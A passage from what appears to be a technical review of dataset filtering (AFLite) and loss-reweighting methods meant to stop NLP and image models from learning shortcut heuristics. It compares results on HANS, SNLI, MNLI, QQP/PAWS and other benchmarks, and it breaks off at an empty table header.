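where E_T is the average over random choices of T. They want the set of at least n examples with the smallest R(S). The number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so an exact search is out of the question. But R(S) is also the average of the predictability scores, which suggests a cheap approximation: delete the highest-scoring examples, recompute the scores and repeat.

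When R(S) is at chance, a linear classifier trained on one part of the data learns nothing that helps on the rest. That is a reasonable goal for a benchmark but an odd one for a training set, because the intended rule also carries over from one part of the data to another. If a linear classifier on Φ(x) can express that rule, the filter will remove the evidence for it too.

### Why the filter retrains its classifiers

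Removing examples changes which rule fits the rest. Take the 10,000 examples of the previous section, where a heuristic h is right on 9,000, and suppose that h is the only cue the classifiers can use. In the early rounds, the classifiers learn h, so the examples h gets right score near 1, and with k = 500 the filter deletes 500 of them each round. After 16 rounds, 1,000 of them remain alongside the 1,000 that h gets wrong. The classifiers can now only guess, so the scores drop to around one half and the filter stops. The remaining examples form the balanced mixture, and nobody had to calculate the fraction f to produce it.

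Suppose the filter overshoots and leaves only 600 successes of h. The next classifiers will learn the reversed heuristic, 1 − h, because it is now right more often than h. The failures of h will then score highest, and the filter will delete 500 of them. A filter that kept using its first classifiers would delete successes of h until only failures remained.

In a synthetic test, Le Bras and colleagues generated points in two concentric rings and used the ring as the label, which a linear classifier can't work out from the coordinates. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label, and the other 25% random noise. Before filtering, a linear classifier scored between 74% and 84%, depending on how far apart the rings were. After filtering and retraining, it scored between 50.7% and 53.4%. A filter that never retrained could create a reversal even from the noise, because it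 would keep the points whose noise happened to predict the wrong ring. The linear classifier trained after filtering could have exploited that pattern, so its near-chance score is good evidence that no such reversal remained.

The intended rule could still be learned after filtering, though less accurately. A non-linear classifier that can represent rings scored between 71% and 91%, down from between 84% and 97% before filtering.

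One experiment on SNLI compared AFLite with a simpler filter that used one model instead of a group of classifiers and deleted the most predictable examples in a single pass. Both filters kept the same number of examples. A RoBERTa model retrained on the single-pass output scored 72.1%, compared with 62.6% for one retrained on AFLite's. A lower score is better here because the filters are meant to remove learnable patterns. Some of the 9.5-point difference may come from a reversed heuristic, but the comparison can't confirm this because the single model could also have missed some ordinary cues.

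The guard against reversal covers only patterns that linear classifiers can read from Φ(x), which AFLite computes once, before deleting any examples. A network trained on the filtered data can still learn new features. AFLite also left some cues in SNLI. RoBERTa could predict 48.5% of the filtered labels from the hypothesis alone, down from 72.0% before filtering. Some of the remaining accuracy arises because the filter kept many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so a model can score above one in three by favouring "neutral".

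Removing too many examples at once also weakens the guard against reversed heuristics. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter test sets and didn't cap the number of test examples it could delete per round. It usually deleted more than half in the first round, so the procedure was close to a single pass. Some of the weakest models scored slightly lower on test sets filtered with weak models than on those filtered with strong ones. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because a filter built on a weak model consistently keeps examples that contradict that model's heuristics, and similar models then do worse than chance on them. A reversed heuristic would do well on such examples.

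### Training on filtered SNLI

For their main training experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI down to 182,000 pairs, about a third of the dataset. They trained RoBERTa on these pairs and tested it on datasets that other researchers had built. Because the filtered set is smaller than the original, they also trained on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs. If the filtered set does better than this size-matched control, the choice of examples must be responsible. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

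| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typos | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

On HANS, the test for overlap heuristics, the model trained on the filtered data clearly beat both alternatives. It was trained on a third as many pairs as the model trained on everything, but scored 18 points higher on the "unbroken stretch" cases. The grammatical-unit result is less certain because its standard deviation across runs was 15 points.

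On other tests, the effect nearly disappears. Le Bras and colleagues report seven scores besides HANS, four from a set of hand-written diagnostic pairs and three from stress tests. With the filtered data, some rose slightly and others fell. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on pairs that depend on who did what to whom, and from 73.5% to 72.0% on pairs with irrelevant text added. The average of the seven was 68.4% with all the data and 68.5% with the filtered data.

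The HANS evaluation also has a serious gap, because Le Bras and colleagues scored only the non-entailed pairs, on which the heuristics fail. A model that never answered "entailment" would get 100% on those pairs. They note that the pairs AFLite removed had more word overlap than the pairs it kept. In one removed pair, "A man smiles" follows from a longer sentence about a smiling man in an apron. Deleting many such pairs weakens the link between overlap and entailment, as intended. But if the deletions went too far and taught the model to treat overlap as a sign of non-entailment, the HANS scores in the table would also rise. Testing the model on the entailed half of HANS, which is the easy half, would have exposed this. The steady scores on the other tests make a complete reversal unlikely, but they can't rule out a partial one on sentences like those in HANS.

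Le Bras and colleagues also took models trained on the full or the filtered SNLI and trained them again on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool a model. Starting from the filtered data raised accuracy in every round, from 58.5% to 65.1%, from 48.3% to 49.1% and from 50.1% to 52.8%. The experiment had no size-matched control, although a smaller starting set would normally be a handicap. Because the models also received new training data, the experiment measures how good a starting point the filtered set is, and is weaker evidence about the rule the models had learned from that set.

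### When the discarded examples were useful

Comparing the filtered data with a random subset of the same size shows whether the filter chose better than chance. Designers who already have the full dataset also need a comparison with that dataset, to decide whether to delete any of it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two comparisons had opposite results.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and trained an image network, EfficientNet-B7, on the result. They tested out-of-distribution performance on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Accuracy was 10.4% with the filtered data, 8.5% with a random 40% and 20.6% with all the data. A smaller version of the network scored 7.2%, 5.9% and 16.5% respectively. Filtering worked slightly better than random selection, but removing 60% of the data still roughly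 halved accuracy on the kind of image that the method should help with.

Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models have an advantage here because they start with strong pretrained features, whereas their image networks had to learn features from ImageNet itself. They also point out that ImageNet has many classes and unevenly distributed images. With such data, an easy photograph of a butterfly can still teach a network a good deal about butterflies.

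WinoGrande offers a starker case. The 79.1% score came from a RoBERTa model trained on all 40,938 available puzzles, including about 31,000 that AFLite had rejected. Sakaguchi and colleagues report in a footnote that both BERT and RoBERTa scored at chance when trained on only the 9,248 puzzles that AFLite kept. Yet RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 puzzles from the unfiltered set. The filtered training set failed even though it matched the test puzzles more closely, since those had all passed the filter too.

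The two training sets differ in size by about 10%, which is far too little to explain a gap of almost 25 points. One possible explanation is that the training run failed. BERT-type models sometimes learn nothing in a particular run, as Zellers and colleagues saw while building HellaSwag. But the result is also what we would expect from AFLite's objective. AFLite selects puzzles so that whatever a classifier learns from some of them won't help with the others, and a model that starts from similar features may have the same problem. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the rejected puzzles that it could use on the hard ones.

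### Human accuracy and disputed labels

AFLite may remove easy examples along with spurious ones, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. When the filter cut SNLI to 92,000 training pairs, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, which should not have happened if it had removed only shortcuts. RoBERTa's accuracy fell much further, from 92.6% to 62.6%. It also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI (MNLI) and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, a question-answering dataset recast as sentence pairs.

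The drop in human accuracy may also reflect the labels. SNLI and MNLI provide five annotators' judgements for each validation pair, so Phang and colleagues could check how much people agreed on the pairs AFLite kept. They ran the filter with features from 18 models. With stronger models, the filter kept pairs on which the annotators agreed less, while the pairs it removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model was used. They could not tell whether the low-agreement pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

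Low agreement makes test scores hard to interpret, and in a training set it means that the network is trained on labels many people would dispute. We would expect this pattern from the previous section's calculation of how a filter concentrates random label errors. However, a filter tends to remove errors that agree with the shortcut. In one of their synthetic datasets, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some points that carried the artificial cue, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points, presumably because the cue matched the wrong label.

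### Question answering and handwritten digits

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the benefit extends beyond language inference. It compared filtering with three alternatives: adding other datasets, generating altered copies of the training examples, and changing the training method to counter biases. On both new tasks, filtering did worse than training on the unfiltered data.

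In the question-answering experiment, Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on Natural Questions to find answers in a passage. AFLite handles only classification, so they devised a substitute. They split the training data into ten parts and predicted the answers in each part with a model trained on the other nine. These models were given only the passages, without the questions. They then ranked the examples by F1, which measures how much the predicted words overlap with the correct answer, and kept the 10% with the lowest scores. The idea is that if a model can guess the answer without the question, the example probably contains a shortcut.

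On six question-answering datasets from other sources, the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.91% to 21.38%, with a drop on every dataset. On Natural Questions itself, the share fell from 63.76% to 49.56%, so the filtered model was worse on ordinary inputs too. The experiment did not include a model trained on a random subset of the same size, and losing 90% of the training data would hurt by itself. The results therefore show that this filter was a bad choice for someone who had the whole dataset, but not that the selected examples were worse than random ones.

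The digit experiment does control for the loss of data. Gokhale and colleagues trained a small image network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on three other digit collections, including photographs of house numbers. Filtering the training data with AFLite lowered average accuracy on those collections from 45.96% to 33.65%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits from 98.40% to 95.27%, nearly tripling the error rate. They then compared filtered and random subsets at a range of sizes, and the random subsets gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so in this experiment the selection itself did harm beyond the loss of data.

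Gokhale and colleagues also report that filtering helped with language inference, but their result does not independently support Le Bras and colleagues' finding. Their scores for the full and filtered data match the earlier paper's to the first decimal place on nearly every test. Gokhale and colleagues describe their filtered set as 10% of SNLI, but the matching scores in the earlier paper come from a set containing about a third of SNLI.

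Their figure for the filtered model on ordinary SNLI pairs has a similar problem. They give 62.6%, compared with 89.6% for the full model, but 62.6% is exactly what Le Bras and colleagues reported for *filtered* test pairs. They also tested both models on SNLI test pairs with small changes to the wording. One set of changes barely affected the full model, which scored 89.4%, while the filtered model scored 72.3% on the same altered pairs. If the changes affected the filtered model just as little, its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was about 72%. In the experiments of Le Bras and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. So the model that did better on HANS may well have lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary pairs, although neither paper reports a direct measurement of this.

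### Why language inference may differ

Much of the disagreement between tasks comes from the choice of test. Scoring only the non-entailed half of HANS favours any method that discourages the overlap heuristics. The other question-answering and digit datasets differ from the training data in source and style, but nobody built them to defeat a shortcut. A cue that works on easy training examples may still work on many of their items, so a network that never learns the cue loses accuracy. Filtering made almost no difference on SNLI's tests other than HANS, so the main question is why it lowered accuracy in the other two tasks but not on these tests.

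One likely reason is that SNLI is redundant. RoBERTa scored 92.6% when trained on all 550,000 pairs and only 4.3 points lower when trained on a random 92,000, so a designer can delete most of SNLI without losing much accuracy. A designer can remove far fewer examples from a set of a few thousand digits, particularly when training a small network. Pretraining probably helps too, for the reason Le Bras and colleagues gave, but it can't be the whole explanation, since BERT is also pretrained and its question-answering accuracy fell sharply.

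The filters also differed. The question-answering version scored every example once and kept the bottom tenth, without retraining the passage-only models on what was left. Nothing in this procedure prevents overshooting. If those models tend to guess the most prominent name or date, for example, BERT could learn to avoid that answer and do worse on ordinary questions. This would be a partial reversal, like the rule "never answer from the first sentence" in the previous section. Gokhale and colleagues did not test for this, and the lower scores could equally come from the loss of data or a higher proportion of bad answers.

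Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering may help with some kinds of shift between training and test data, but not with others. Designers seldom know in advance which kind they will face, so it is hard to decide whether to filter and how much.

### Tests on newer models

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) suggests that a general filter is a poor choice when designers already know the cue they want to remove. It applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that asks models to tell true answers from false ones. After AFLite cut the benchmark to 476 pairs of answers, a classifier that used only surface features could still distinguish true from false with an AUC of 0.603, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a filter aimed at six surface features, the AUC was 0.528 at the same size. The experiment concerns a test set, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from either version.

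Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) ran a related training experiment on a newer model in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model from 2024, on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They then replaced up to 500 pairs per label with pairs the fine-tuned model had got wrong, keeping the total at 10,000. As a control, they made the same number of replacements at random. Their method is much milder than AFLite because it keeps at least 85% of the original training set.

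The misclassified pairs did not improve average accuracy. On six difficult test sets from other sources, it was 59.39%, compared with 59.62% for the original training set and 59.51% for the random replacements. On five easier test sets, it was 78.62%, compared with 79.63% for the original training set and 79.16% for the random replacements. These differences are too small to show that the misclassified pairs did harm.

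Bad labels are probably the cause. Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 of the misclassified pairs and disagreed with the label in 54% of cases, compared with 4% in the original data. The fine-tuned model's predictions differ from about 7.5% of SNLI labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong and the model rarely repeats those errors, about half of these mismatches will involve wrong labels, which is close to the observed 54%. The close match is partly luck, because the 4% estimate rests on only two pairs out of 50, and one author made the judgements on a task where people often differ.

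Choosing pairs on which the model was *uncertain* worked better. Stacey and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the three labels. This measure ignores the recorded label, so a pair doesn't count as uncertain when the model confidently disagrees with a bad label. Of the chosen pairs, 24% had disputed labels, less than half the share among the misclassified pairs. Accuracy on the difficult test sets rose to 61.07%, and a repeat with 20 runs confirmed the improvement. Accuracy on the easier sets was 80.28%, close to the original 79.63%. The method left most of the ordinary examples in the training set.

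## Giving hard examples more weight during training

Reweighting keeps all the training data and changes only how much each example influences the model. Most of the methods below date from 2019 to 2023, and researchers tested them mainly on BERT, so the results come from models that are now outdated. The results do include accuracy on ordinary examples alongside accuracy on examples that defy the heuristic, a comparison the filtering experiments often lacked.

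### Residual fitting, or product of experts

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed a method with three steps.

1. Train a weak model on features that should not be enough for the task, such as the hypothesis alone or measures of how many words the two sentences share.
2. Freeze the weak model and train the main model so that the two together predict the label.
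3. Discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

Write w(k) for the probability the weak model gives to label k, and m(k) for the main model's. The combined probability is

p(k) = w(k) · m(k) / Σ_j w(j) · m(j).

Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-probabilities, and the name "product of experts" comes from this product. If the correct label is y, the loss is

−log p(y) = −log m(y) − log w(y) + log Σ_j w(j) · m(j).

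The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a constant, because the weak model is frozen. The third grows as the two models agree, so it penalises the main model for repeating the weak one.

The main model computes a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for label k is p(k) − 1 if k is the correct label, and p(k) otherwise. In ordinary training, m(k) replaces p(k) in this gradient.

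In both of the earlier sentence pairs about lawyers, all or nearly all of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 98% for each pair, and the other two labels 1% each. The first pair is entailed. The second pair, in which the lawyer and the doctors swap places, is not entailed, and we will suppose its label is "neutral". An untrained main model gives each label a probability of one third.

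| | Ordinary training, either pair | Residual fitting, easy pair | Residual fitting, heuristic-defying pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 33% | 98% | 1% |
| Loss in bits | 1.58 | 0.03 | 6.64 |
| Upward push on the correct label's score | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

On the easy pair, training barely constrains the main model's answer. If the main model gives the correct label only 10% and splits the rest evenly, its loss on its own would be 3.3 bits, but the combined model still gives "entailment" 92%, for a loss of 0.13 bits. The main model's probability for "entailment" could fall to about 0.5% before the combined answer changed. Once the designers discard the weak model, such a main model gets this pair wrong. On the heuristic-defying pair, the combined model rates "neutral" and "entailment" equally only when the main model rates "neutral" 98 times as probable as "entailment".

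Whether this teaches the reversed heuristic depends on whether the weak model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose there are two labels and the heuristic is right 90% of the time. If the weak model assigns the heuristic's answer a probability of 90%, the combined model already makes the best use of the heuristic, and the main model cannot lower the loss by following or opposing it. If the weak model assigns 98%, the main model can lower the loss by partially reversing the heuristic. Using the heuristic alone, it does best by assigning that answer 15.5%. If the weak model assigns only 70%, the main model does best at 79% and so keeps much of the shortcut.

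He et al. trained BERT on MNLI with a weak model built on word-overlap features. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. On HANS they report F1, which combines how many pairs of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. Averaged over the three heuristics, F1 on the non-entailed pairs rose from 6.7 to 57.7. It also rose on the entailed pairs, from 67.3 to 74.8, so BERT had not simply learned to treat overlap as a sign of non-entailment. Weaker networks lost more accuracy on MNLI. Decomposable Attention, an older model that ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, presumably because it could learn little that the weak model had not already captured.

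The same paper tests deletion directly. When BERT was trained only on the examples the weak model got wrong, its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell to 51.7%. On SNLI, an older network, ESIM, scored 22.2% after deletion with a bag-of-words weak model (one that ignores word order), well below the 33% expected from guessing. On HANS, BERT's F1 was about 66 on non-entailed pairs and 8 on entailed ones, while a model that always answers "non-entailment" would score 66.7 and 0. This pattern is very close to the reversal that the arithmetic predicts for training on failures alone, and a shortage of data would not easily explain accuracy below chance.

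The gains from residual fitting are harder to interpret. Residual fitting with a weak model that was given only the hypothesis, and so could not measure overlap, still raised F1 on the non-entailed pairs to 48.1, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The team trained BERT for eight passes through the data with residual fitting and four without. In the 2022 talk, He notes that HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off, and that longer training alone can outperform the debiasing methods. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra passes.

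### The loss of ordinary accuracy and a repair

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, examined how these methods reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.2%, but its MNLI test accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Most of the lost accuracy was on examples that the weak model could solve. Adding the weak model back at test time restored the MNLI accuracy but returned the HANS score to its earlier low level.

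The trade-off was much worse for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. The heuristic is again word overlap. PAWS is a test set for the same task, made up of question pairs that share nearly all their words, so the heuristic is right on the duplicates, which are the easy examples, and wrong on the non-duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

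| Training | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

With product of experts, BERT gained 40 points on the questions that defied the heuristic and lost 26 on the easy ones. It had become less likely to label anything a duplicate, which was only part of what the designers wanted it to learn.

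Confidence regularization is the repair that Utama and colleagues propose. They first train an ordinary BERT as a "teacher" and record its probabilities t(k) for every training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to β, the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label:

target(k) = t(k)^(1−β) / Σ_j t(j)^(1−β).

A second BERT learns to reproduce the targets. The target equals the teacher's prediction when β is 0 and approaches an even spread over the labels as β approaches 1. For a teacher that gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and a weak model with β = 0.8, the target is about 47%, 26% and 26%. Training on this example still favours the correct label but no longer rewards high confidence in it. Product of experts doesn't guarantee that training on easy examples will still favour the correct label.

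This method raised HANS accuracy to 69.1% without lowering MNLI accuracy. On FEVER, where a model checks a claim against evidence, it raised ordinary accuracy from 85.8% to 86.4%. On a FEVER test set built to defeat guessing from the claim alone, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 60.5%. Product of experts reached 61.7% on that test set, but its accuracy on ordinary claims fell to 83.3%.

The repair worked less well on QQP, as the table shows. The weak model gave the correct label a probability above 80% on over half the QQP examples, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. Most QQP targets were therefore nearly flat, and BERT had too little to learn from. On MNLI, training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities alone raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, so part of the MNLI result has nothing to do with the heuristic.

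### Finding easy examples without naming the heuristic

All of these weak models used features that someone had chosen with a shortcut in mind. Dagaev and colleagues instead used a deliberately small image network to find the easy images. They weight each image by 1 − p, where p is the small network's probability for the correct label, and then train a large network on the weighted loss.

With two labels, this weighting can reproduce the balanced mixture from earlier. Suppose a heuristic is right on 9,000 of 10,000 examples, and the small network always assigns 90% probability to the heuristic's answer. Each example the heuristic gets right then has weight 0.1, and each one it gets wrong has weight 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 900. If the small network is overconfident and assigns 98% instead, the examples the heuristic gets wrong have most of the total weight, and training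 again favors the reversed heuristic.

Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They marked 30% of the training images with a shortcut, either a short coloured line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the marker matched the class and badly when the marker belonged to the other class. After training with example weights from the small network, it did about equally well with matching markers, misleading markers and no markers, though the weighting slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. This was an easy test, however, because no training image had the wrong marker, so the weighting couldn't have taught the network to reverse the shortcut.

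Training with weights from a second *large* network gave worse results on unmarked images than ordinary training did. A classifier that used these weights to tell marked from unmarked images was right 70% of the time, no better than calling every image unmarked. With the small network's weights, it was right about 91% of the time. The large network had learned both kinds of image well, so its confidence could not be used to identify which ones contained a shortcut. The small network also tended to help less on pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because it could learn some of the intended rule on those pairs.

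Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same trouble in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They first trained a smaller model alone, froze it and trained a larger model in an ensemble with it. Accuracy was always poor and sometimes near chance. The smaller model had probably learned valid ways of doing the task, which the larger one then avoided.

Clark and colleagues trained both models together. The main loss applies to the combined prediction, and a small extra loss on the smaller model ensures that it, rather than the larger model, learns the simple patterns. A further constraint discourages the two from using the same information. On questions about images, in a test where the usual answers to each type of question had changed, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 77.0% to 74.0%. These results include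 letting the smaller model rule out absurd answers at test time, because some shortcuts are useful, such as expecting a number after "how many". Without the smaller model's help, accuracy was 66.1% on the changed test and 72.7% on the ordinary one.

### A second round on the examples a model misses

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, use a simpler schedule. They call an example forgettable if a model gets it right during training and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They find these examples with a weak model, then train BERT on the full dataset and then again on the forgettable examples alone.

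A bag-of-words model identified 63,390 forgettable pairs in MNLI. A second round of training on these pairs raised HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on the same number of random pairs gave 63.6% on HANS and 84.3% on MNLI, so the choice of pairs mattered. On QQP, ordinary accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.0%, while accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%. On FEVER, scores improved on both the ordinary examples and those that defy the heuristic.

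The order of training is essential. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also trained BERT on nothing but forgettable pairs:

| Training pairs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 17,748 that BERT itself forgot | 49.6 | 37.9 |
| 17,748 random | 74.7 | 50.8 |
| 63,390 that the bag-of-words model forgot | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| 63,390 random | 79.9 | 51.8 |

Training on the pairs that BERT itself forgot made it worse on both tests. In the full dataset, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, but among the pairs the bag-of-words model forgot, the entailed ones share fewer. A model that starts by training on these pairs can learn to treat overlap as a sign of non-entailment. The pairs BERT forgot don't show this reversal, so a more likely cause of its worse results is bad labels, which are more common among the selected pairs. After training on the full dataset, BERT has a rule that works on easy pairs,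 and a short second round of training at a lower learning rate doesn't destroy it.

The second round probably didn't teach BERT much new grammar. BERT could already separate most entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones if it answered "entailment" only at a very high probability. The second round lowered the best threshold to 50%, which is useful but not the same as learning the intended rule. The same model did not improve on stress tests or on Adversarial NLI.

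*Just Train Twice* (2021) also trains two models in sequence. The first is an ordinary model, regularised so that it doesn't fit every example. The second is trained from scratch on all the data, with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) explains that this in effect treats the errors as members of an unlabelled minority group. The method is meant to raise accuracy on the group where the model does worst, when group labels for the training data would be too expensive.

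Keeping the easy examples protects against reversal only if the extra weight on hard examples is moderate. If that weight were far above the level that balances the heuristic's successes and failures, the training loss would behave almost as if the examples where the heuristic succeeds had been removed.

### Weights from the main model's own loss

Focal loss needs no weak model. If p is the main model's probability for the correct label, the loss on an example is

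−(1 − p)^γ · log p,

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls as p rises. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. At γ = 5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps a hundred-thousandth of its usual loss and one with p = 0.1 keeps 59%. Researchers designed it for detecting objects in images, where easy examples can outnumber hard ones by 10,000 to one.

Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tested focal loss on MNLI in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. At γ = 5, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 59.5%, but its ordinary MNLI accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.7%. Its accuracy on the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong also fell, from 76.1% to 74.4%. At γ = 10, all three scores were lower than at γ = 5.

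Rajič and colleagues then added 1,000 HANS examples to the training data. With the ordinary loss, BERT scored 94.2% on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. With focal loss at γ = 5, it scored only 67.6% on HANS. The test pairs come from the same kind of templates as the added examples, so 94% overstates what BERT had learned about language. Still, focal loss hurt accuracy when the training data contained plenty of clear counterexamples. They found that focal loss makes the network less certain in general, because the loss falls only slightly when a fairly confident answer becomes a very confident one.

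Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, use a small auxiliary network to set the weight of each training example. The main model learns to lower the weighted loss while the auxiliary network learns to raise it, so the kinds of example on which the main model does badly get more weight. The main model first trains normally for three passes, which gives it time to pick up the shortcuts. The method also adds a constant to each weight so that every easy example still contributes to training.

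With that constant, BERT scored 83.6% on MNLI and 72.8% on HANS. Without it, the auxiliary network could reduce an easy example's weight to zero, and the scores were 80.1% and 69.9%. On QQP, removing the constant lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.1 points and PAWS accuracy by 2.4 points. So the easy examples helped even on inputs where the heuristic fails.

Some of the examples with the highest weights had dubious labels. One pair is labelled "neutral", although its premise, "Some people do I know", appears to entail its hypothesis, "I do know some people". Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge that noisy labels can mislead the auxiliary network, as well as any other method that targets high losses.

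### How large the gains are

The next table compares BERT before and after each method. HANS accuracy here covers both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Method | MNLI, ordinary pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.6 → 84.7 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Small and large model trained together | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
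| Second round on forgettable pairs | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |
| Focal loss, γ = 5 | 83.8 → 82.7 | 52.2 → 59.5 |
| Minimax weights | 84.4 → 83.6 | 62.6 → 72.8 |

Every method raised HANS accuracy, and all but one lowered ordinary accuracy by about a point. But the starting HANS scores differ by more than ten points, even though all are for the same model with ordinary training. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) got 54% from ordinary BERT with a standard training program and 69%, averaged over 16 runs, with their own program and the same architecture. A change of training set-up can therefore raise HANS accuracy more than any method in the table. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, and a gain of three or four points means little without many runs.

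Larger models helped more consistently. In the same experiments, RoBERTa-large with ordinary training scored 82% on HANS and 90% on MNLI, so accuracy rose both on examples that defy the heuristic and on ordinary ones. Reweighting can add to this gain. In their own setup, Korakakis and Vlachos used it to raise RoBERTa-large from 74.9% to 79.1% on HANS. Larger models still need hard examples. In results reported by He, pretrained models do badly on HANS if the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are missing from training.

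### Easy, ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues use dataset cartography to divide examples more finely than right or wrong, based on the probability the model gives each example's label during training. This probability stays low for the hard-to-learn examples described earlier, stays high for easy-to-learn examples, and swings from one pass to the next for ambiguous ones.

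Ambiguous examples were the most useful for reaching high performance. Easy examples contributed less to the final score, but they helped training make progress at all. Hard-to-learn examples were often errors. These results suggest that training should emphasise examples on which the model's predictions are still uncertain, and that the training set needs some easy examples for learning to get started.

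Bhargava and colleagues tested that advice on MNLI. They trained each model first on easy examples making up a quarter of the data, then on growing amounts of either hard or ambiguous examples. For RoBERTa-large, a hard subset of about a quarter of MNLI gave good accuracy on both MNLI and HANS, but the good HANS accuracy disappeared when they added another 13% of the data. They found no such subset for BERT. Ambiguous examples did no better. With 5% of the data, RoBERTa-large began to succeed on HANS, but it lost that ability before reaching 60% accuracy on MNLI. A subset that works for one model and stops working with slightly more data is of little practical use, especially since finding it required the HANS scores.

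More recently, in the 2025 GPT-4o-mini experiment described earlier, Stacey and colleagues improved accuracy on difficult test sets by adding pairs the model was undecided about, but not by adding pairs it got wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) also apply reweighting in preference training, to pairs of answers that differ only in style.

### When removing the shortcut does not produce the skill

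HANS and PAWS each test for a known heuristic, so a good score doesn't show what the model uses instead. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks in which they controlled every shortcut. Three used lists of numbers and three used sentences. Each training set contained two shortcuts, one that the debiasing methods targeted and one that they did not. In the commonsense task, the model had to decide what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "he" means the sniper in a sentence about a sniper and a terrorist.

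The team measured how often BERT's answers agreed with each shortcut, where 50% means the shortcut had no influence. In the commonsense task, reweighting cut agreement with the targeted shortcut from 92% to 47%, but agreement with the hidden shortcut rose from 73% to 100%. Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut stayed at chance (50.2% before, 51.1% after). Product of experts had nearly the same effect. An evaluation that checked only the targeted shortcut would have made both methods look successful.

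With confidence regularization, BERT's agreement with the hidden shortcut fell to 65%, but its accuracy without shortcuts was still at chance. So it had neither switched fully to the other cue nor learned the task.

Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the data, leaving the targeted one as the only shallow cue. If shortcuts were all that stood in the way, debiasing should now have produced the skill. Results depended on the task:

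| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
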